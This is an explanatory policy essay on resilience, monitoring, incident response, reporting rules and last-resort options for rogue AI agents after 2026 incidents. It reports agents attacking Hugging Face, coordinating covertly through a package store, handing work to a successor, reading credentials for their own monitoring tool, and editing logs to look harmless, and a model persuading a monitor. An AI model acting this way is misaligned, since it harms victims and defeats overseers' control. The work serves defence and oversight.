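Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype* that self-serving hype about the incidents steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI more broadly as a technology whose risks society can manage without drastic intervention. It recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

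Resilience is the ability to withstand a shock, keep essential services going and recover. A policy based on resilience doesn't require exact predictions of what an AI system will do. Narayanan and Kapoor value this because they want policy to work under uncertainty. They warn that drastic measures to control a superintelligent AI could make things much worse if AI turns out to be more ordinary.

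After the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan presented their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They say the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis and expects the problem to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. If that expectation is right, safeguards outside the model become more important, because developers will find it harder to predict a model's behavior from its reasoning.

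The infrastructure cases support the resilience argument. Ukrainian crews restored power, Maersk's staff moved most of its cargo, and banks stopped most of the Bangladesh theft. None of these responses depended on whether a person or an AI agent had given the commands. Likewise, a float switch stops a tank from overfilling regardless of who or what gave the command to fill it.

The usual reply is that many existing checks rely on human attackers being slow, few and easily discouraged. Speed is the simplest problem. An employee can question a suspicious transfer that is requested in the afternoon and sent the next morning, but nobody could have reviewed Knight's orders as they went out.

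An agent that makes many attempts can succeed even if almost all of them fail. Suppose each attempt has to get past three independent checks, and each check misses 10% of attempts. Only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three, but after 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Most of the July agents' actions also failed, yet the attack on Hugging Face still succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, since repeating a useless command won't make it work, so the calculation shows only why a low failure rate for the checks can mislead.

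A rogue agent's work can continue without it. According to Greenblatt's summary of the METR and Redwood review, the agent that started the July message board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent then organised much of the group's research into cheating. Stopping only the first agent after the handover would not have stopped that work.

This is a strong argument against relying on checks that need human attention, but a much weaker one against resilience in general. If the system in the example stopped everything after ten failed attempts, the chance of a success would fall to about 1%. Caps, automatic stops and physical switches can act as quickly as an agent. OpenAI regards the attack as a major change in the threat, but it still recommends resilience, in the form of several overlapping, independent controls, so that one flaw can't defeat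 them all.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because an unusual technology makes it even more important not to slow the development of defences. The two sides can therefore agree on stronger safeguards for a payment network while disagreeing about how capable AI will become.

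A harder problem is that part of the resilience programme could itself reduce resilience. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* advises policymakers to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". Diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through the economy, can help defenders find flaws and respond to incidents. But it can also put agents in charge of more control points and leave fewer people who know how to do the work without them.

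Recovery also takes longer when many sites fail together, because repair crews are limited. Suppose a region's crews can restore 60 sites a day. If six sites fail, customers may have service back within hours, but if 600 fail together, some will wait ten days. The Ukrainian attack was much closer to the six-site case, so its quick recovery is weak evidence about how quickly a region could recover from the larger failure. A utility that uses AI to reduce its staff should work out how many crews it would need if an error reached all its sites on the same day.

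## Monitoring and incident response

Repair crews can't do much until somebody has noticed a problem and stopped it from spreading. Both steps are harder with a rogue agent than with most faults, because several companies usually hold different parts of the evidence. In July 2026, Hugging Face could see that it was under attack but didn't know whose agents were responsible. They were OpenAI's, and OpenAI had detailed records of their work but didn't know they were attacking Hugging Face.

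### Who can see what

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The agent's instructions, written reasoning and commands | What the commands do inside someone else's systems |
| An infrastructure provider, such as a cloud company or bank | Accounts, payments, commands and network traffic | Why someone gave a command, or whether a person or an agent wrote it |
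| The victim | Unfamiliar logins, altered files or missing money | Whose agent it was, and what else it was doing |

Suppose a company tells an agent to protect its customer database, and the agent rents a server with the company's card and copies the database there without permission. The agent's developer has records of an agent making a backup. The cloud provider sees a new customer uploading a large file, and the bank sees a $40 card payment. Each record looks harmless on its own, and the company may not find out until it checks its card statement.

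The developer can monitor a model in the most detail, but often sees less once the model is on sale. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) points out that some model providers let business customers turn off all logging of inputs and outputs. A software vendor that builds an agent into its product can see how the agent behaves across all its clients, but each client sees only what the agent does for that client. If an agent runs an open-weight model on a rented server, no developer is monitoring it, and the cloud provider may be the only company able to notice anything.

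### Ten practices for developers

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the US government's main advice on handling such incidents. Its ten voluntary practices are for developers, but the agencies say the practices may also suit companies that use highly capable agents.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
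| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitors work, and secure them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly |

The technical controls are based on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Developers should therefore give an agent only the access its task needs. They should also restrict its network access, if possible to a list of approved destinations, and send permitted traffic through a gateway they monitor.

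The agencies also want developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels, and to use each piece of infrastructure once and then discard it. This advice fits the case of OpenAI's agents better, because they used an approved package store for their messages. If every test had had its own package store, the agents could not have used it as a shared message board.

For shutdowns, the agencies recommend a way to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent, a policy that sets out in advance how to respond to particular situations, and software that can enforce the policy automatically. Such a policy could have saved OpenAI much of the five and a half hours between its last alert and the start of the shutdown. CyberScoop reports that the guidance also calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This makes sense for restarting, when there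 is time to study the risks, but requiring an executive's approval to pause would give the agent more time to do harm.

The agencies also want developers to prepare for near-misses, which they define as events that could foreseeably have become control incidents but didn't. Developers should have clear criteria for recognising them and a scale for rating their severity. With these in place, OpenAI might have taken its agents' first notes to one another more seriously in May.

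Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that the leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. An AI monitor can make the same mistakes as the agent it monitors. One monitor, for example, accepted Mythos 5's arguments that the internet was simulated. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI, and working with independent outside auditors.

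Critics quoted by CyberScoop want those auditors to include established security firms, and say that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. An investigation of the Hugging Face attack needed both a security firm's skill in tracing an intruder through a network and METR's greater experience in judging why an agent did something.

### What victims get from the practices

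Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance's structure gives this criticism some support, since only the eighth of its ten practices is about coordinating with the people affected. The other nine mainly concern what developers do with their own systems or what they tell the government and the public.

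The agencies do ask developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel would help a victim that knew whose agent it was dealing with, but Hugging Face did not know. Other victims may not know that anything has happened. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed Claude's break-in, so they depended on Anthropic to tell them. The practices are voluntary, so a developer can follow the advice on shutdowns and still be slow to notify the victim.

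Besides a notification, a victim also needs to know which credentials the agent copied and what it changed, and the developer's transcripts may contain the only full record. Parnes's criticism is therefore a good reason to write separate guidance for victims and to give them a right to the relevant records. It is a weaker reason to reject the ten practices, because an agent will usually do less harm to everyone else if its developer stops it quickly.

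### Advice for organisations that use agents

The guidance that six agencies from five countries issued in May 2026, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, covers a much wider group of organisations, including those that run critical infrastructure. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and its partners divide the risks into five kinds:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In one of their examples, a purchasing agent can reach a company's email, contracts and financial systems, so an attacker who compromises one of its tools can approve payments.
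- Design and configuration risks come from a careless set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions when it starts and never again.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from connecting agents and tools, because one agent's mistake can spread to others that trust its output.
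- Accountability risks arise when so many agents contribute to a decision that nobody can work out which one caused the error.

Only the behaviour risks correspond closely to rogue agents as NIST, NSA and CISA describe them. ASD's ACSC and its partners use "rogue agents" mainly for agents that an attacker has compromised, and the October definition of a control incident excludes those. But the privileges an organisation grants an agent limit the damage it can do, whether or not an attacker has compromised it.

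The agencies say that the people who design or run a system, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An agent should need approval for any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. Organisations should rate each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily they could reverse it.

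Approval works only if the approver has time to think. If an agent asks for approval 400 times a day and each request takes a minute to check, the approver spends almost seven hours a day checking. Bollinger and colleagues found that people also review an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful. One of their interviewees expected that in some cases people would let AI do harmful things "because they got lazy". It is therefore better to require approval for a few consequential actions than for everything. Some systems, such as Knight Capital's order router, act too quickly for approval to help, so they need automatic limits.

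The agencies suggest that several agents could jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person should also approve high-stakes ones. Relying on agents alone looks weak after the Hugging Face attack, in which an agent ran unauthorised code once another agent had approved it. Approval by other agents would be more convincing if those agents ran on different models and couldn't exchange messages with the requesting agent.

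The agencies' overall advice, that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", is stricter than current practice. CISA acknowledged when it announced the guidance that agents were already entering mission-critical environments. The more often organisations ignore this advice, the more they will need hard limits on what their agents can do.

### Defending against attackers who use agents

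CISA's 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), covers AI agents that people deliberately use in cyberattacks. An agentic offensive framework is a ready-made program that uses AI agents for several stages of an attack. CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks in every corner of the world*).

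According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers move faster and try more targets, but attackers still exploit the same weaknesses as before, so most of its advice is familiar. CISA recommends that organisations connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates promptly, limit permissions, and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. It also advises them to watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, and to copy their logs to a separate, protected system. Protecting logs matters for rogue agents too, because an agent in AISI's tests edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless.

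CISA also wants organisations to decide who may take emergency action, and to approve and test those actions, before an incident. This would help against a rogue agent as much as against a criminal. The rest of the advice helps most when an agent breaks in, because an agent that already has permission to use a company's device-management console could erase laptops without triggering most of these alarms.

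In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), several security executives said that small organisations would need more than advice. Harry Thomas of Frenos said that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, a fourth should hear about it while there is still time to act. He pointed out that an employee at a small water utility who gets such a warning at 2 a.m. may have to work out what they can disconnect without cutting off the water. Thomas and Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens want the government to help pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share.

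Both men work for security companies that could benefit from the spending, but their account is plausible because many utilities are already short of staff. Larger organisations may not be ready either. The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, who advises companies on data and cyber incidents, says not many have updated their response plans for AI (Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*).

### Looking for rogue agents from outside

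In a June 2026 study, Bollinger and colleagues asked whether outsiders could detect an out-of-control AI system without its developer's help. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cyber operations and the use of public information in investigations. They worked from two threat models.

In the first, a power-seeking agent escapes from its developer and accumulates computing power, money and other resources. In the second, which they call institutional compromise, an organisation gives an agent legitimate access to an important system and the agent gradually goes beyond what anyone intended. In their hypothetical example, a military supply agent reroutes equipment to improve its efficiency scores and leaves front-line troops short. They give priority to the second threat because AI systems already have the abilities it requires. The cases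 of Replit and OpenAI's package store support that choice, since both began with access that people had granted.

The study lists 12 kinds of signal and rates how practical and how useful each would be:

| Signal | How practical | How useful |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needed | High | High |
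| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| An agent copying itself or making unexpected outside connections | Low, unless regulators grant access | High |
| Purchasing and budget records that drift from an institution's stated aims | High | Medium |
| Activity that continues day and night at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

The transcripts have the most evidence behind them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. That is about one incident for every 260 transcripts, though people are more likely to share strange conversations than ordinary ones. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, but the number of people using agents and posting about them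 may also have risen, so the increase doesn't show how much more likely models became to scheme.

One interviewee called monitoring traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", because an agent using one of the best models has to keep contacting the few companies that can run it. But according to the study, ordinary software now contacts them constantly too. Cloud companies and network operators can see much more of this traffic than the public can. The method would miss an agent that uses a small open-weight model on its own GPU, or one still inside its developer's network, as OpenAI's agents were in July.

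Public information has already helped uncover incidents, but only after they happened. Researchers found thousands of messages from OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, and a journalist used PyPI's public log to correct Anthropic's account of how long its harmful package had been available. Bollinger and colleagues likewise conclude that public sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They seem most valuable as a check on what companies say about their own agents.

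### False alarms and mistaken identity

Security specialists have tried for years to detect unusual behaviour automatically. "We never really succeeded at that," one told Bollinger and colleagues, who report that human-written lists of known threats have worked better in practice.

Rogue agents are hard to detect partly because they are rare. Suppose a cloud company has a million accounts, and rogue agents control ten of them. A monitor that catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise nine correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

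If the company acted only when a second, equally accurate and independent monitor flagged the same account, it would get about eight correct alarms and 100 false ones, so one in 13 would be real. This is a large improvement for the loss of one correct alarm. Real monitors are rarely independent, because a legitimate business that suddenly grows may look suspicious to all of them. But a cloud company and a bank observe quite different things, so combining their evidence should help more than adding another monitor at the same company.

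A software engineer in the study thought it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between rogue agents and human criminals, because agents increasingly use the same accounts, devices and websites as people. The engineer recommended treating rogue agents like human intruders.

That is good advice for the first hour, when the victim needs to revoke the credential no matter who is using it. After that, it matters more whether the intruder is a criminal or a rogue agent. If it is an agent running on a developer's machines, the developer may be able to stop it everywhere at once and supply a record of what it did, but a victim that assumes it is dealing with a criminal may not think to ask the developer for help.

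### Who has to report an incident

California was the first US state to set a deadline for AI developers to report safety incidents. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

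California's reporting duty covers only certain incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Hugging Face attack might not have qualified, because it injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability, although it was clearly a control incident by the federal definition. A state that wants to hear about such attacks before one causes an injury would need a broader definition.

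A shorter deadline also does not speed up detection. OpenAI announced its role in the attack one day after its investigators made the connection, well within either state's limit, and most of the delay came before they made it.

Cloud, payment and advertising companies have some reporting duties, but none that closely fits a takeover by a rogue AI agent. In the European Union, cloud companies and social networks must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident affecting their services. American banks have 36 hours to tell their regulator about a serious computer-security incident, and usually 30 days to report a suspicious transaction. CISA has proposed that operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to the security website Tech Jacks Solutions.

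Customers can also use contracts to require suppliers to report security incidents within a time limit that the customer sets. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)* recommend this, and a later version adds vulnerabilities. Such a contract protects the supplier's customers but gives no rights to a third party whom one of those customers harms.

Most of these rules apply when a company's own systems suffer an incident or when the company suspects a crime. If a rogue agent pays for a cloud server and uses it to attack a hospital, the cloud company's service is still working normally, so the company may not have to report anything, even if it notices that the customer looks like an agent. The same could be true of an advertising platform if an agent bought misleading ads through a verified account. In November 2026, NIST listed the sharing of incident information and the division of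 responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Agent identification and shared alerts

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that an organisation give each agent its own identity with a cryptographic key, keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any others. This is practical inside one organisation, which controls its own systems and knows which agents it has installed.

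Extending the idea to the whole internet would let a website or bank ask an agent to identify whoever is responsible for it. A victim would then know who to contact, which could have saved Hugging Face several days. The tokens that Visa and Mastercard issue to shopping agents already do something similar for card payments.

The main objection to agent identification is that a rogue agent has little reason to identify itself. It could use a person's account or another agent's key, and a website can't turn away every visitor without an agent identity, since most of them are people. So identification would be a poor way to find rogue agents. It could still help restrict particular powers, such as making large payments, because a service could refuse them to anyone who hasn't identified themselves.

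Identification could also harm privacy. If a personal assistant showed the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bank and a political group, the three could combine their records about its owner. Giving the assistant a different identifier for each service would reduce this danger if only the issuer could link them and did so only for a serious incident.

Each company sees only part of what happened, and sharing alerts would address this. Bollinger and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for infrastructure companies to share data with independent monitors. One of their interviewees thought voluntary sharing "deeply unlikely", because companies distrust one another and have little to gain, and saw regulation as the only realistic way to make companies share. Banking offers a partial precedent, since American law protects banks from liability, under certain conditions, when they share suspicions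 about money laundering with one another.

An incorrect alert could do more damage once companies share it, because an innocent customer might lose a bank account and a cloud account on the same day. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing technical facts, such as a stolen credential, and leaving out customers' names. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised from credentials that they were investigating the same attack. Customers would also need a quick way to appeal.

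Shared alerts could also help a rogue agent if it could read them and learn which of its activities someone had noticed. This danger is realistic because the secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July included credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. Access to any alert system would need to be separate from the systems that agents use.

### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a 2025 RAND paper by Michael Vermeer, examines three drastic ways governments could respond if these measures failed and a rogue AI had spread across the world's computers.

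Governments could detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics over large areas, though shielded computers could survive. The pulses would also wreck the power and communications systems people depend on, and another country might mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but hard to do, because thousands of organisations in different countries run its networks and engineers designed it to keep working when parts fail. A shutdown would disrupt payments and hospitals, and make it harder for the people fighting the AI to coordinate. It would not switch off copies of the AI already running inside a data centre.

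The third option is to release other AI systems to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. This might spare more infrastructure, but people could lose control of those systems too. Vermeer concludes that none of the options is dependable, and that preparing them would take substantial planning and international coordination.

The incidents of 2026 fell far short of this scenario, and OpenAI stopped its agents by revoking credentials and shutting down their tests. If such measures failed, governments and companies could disconnect a data centre or suspend one developer's models before resorting to a global shutdown. These steps would be far less disruptive than any of Vermeer's options, but they work only while the agents are still running in a few known places.
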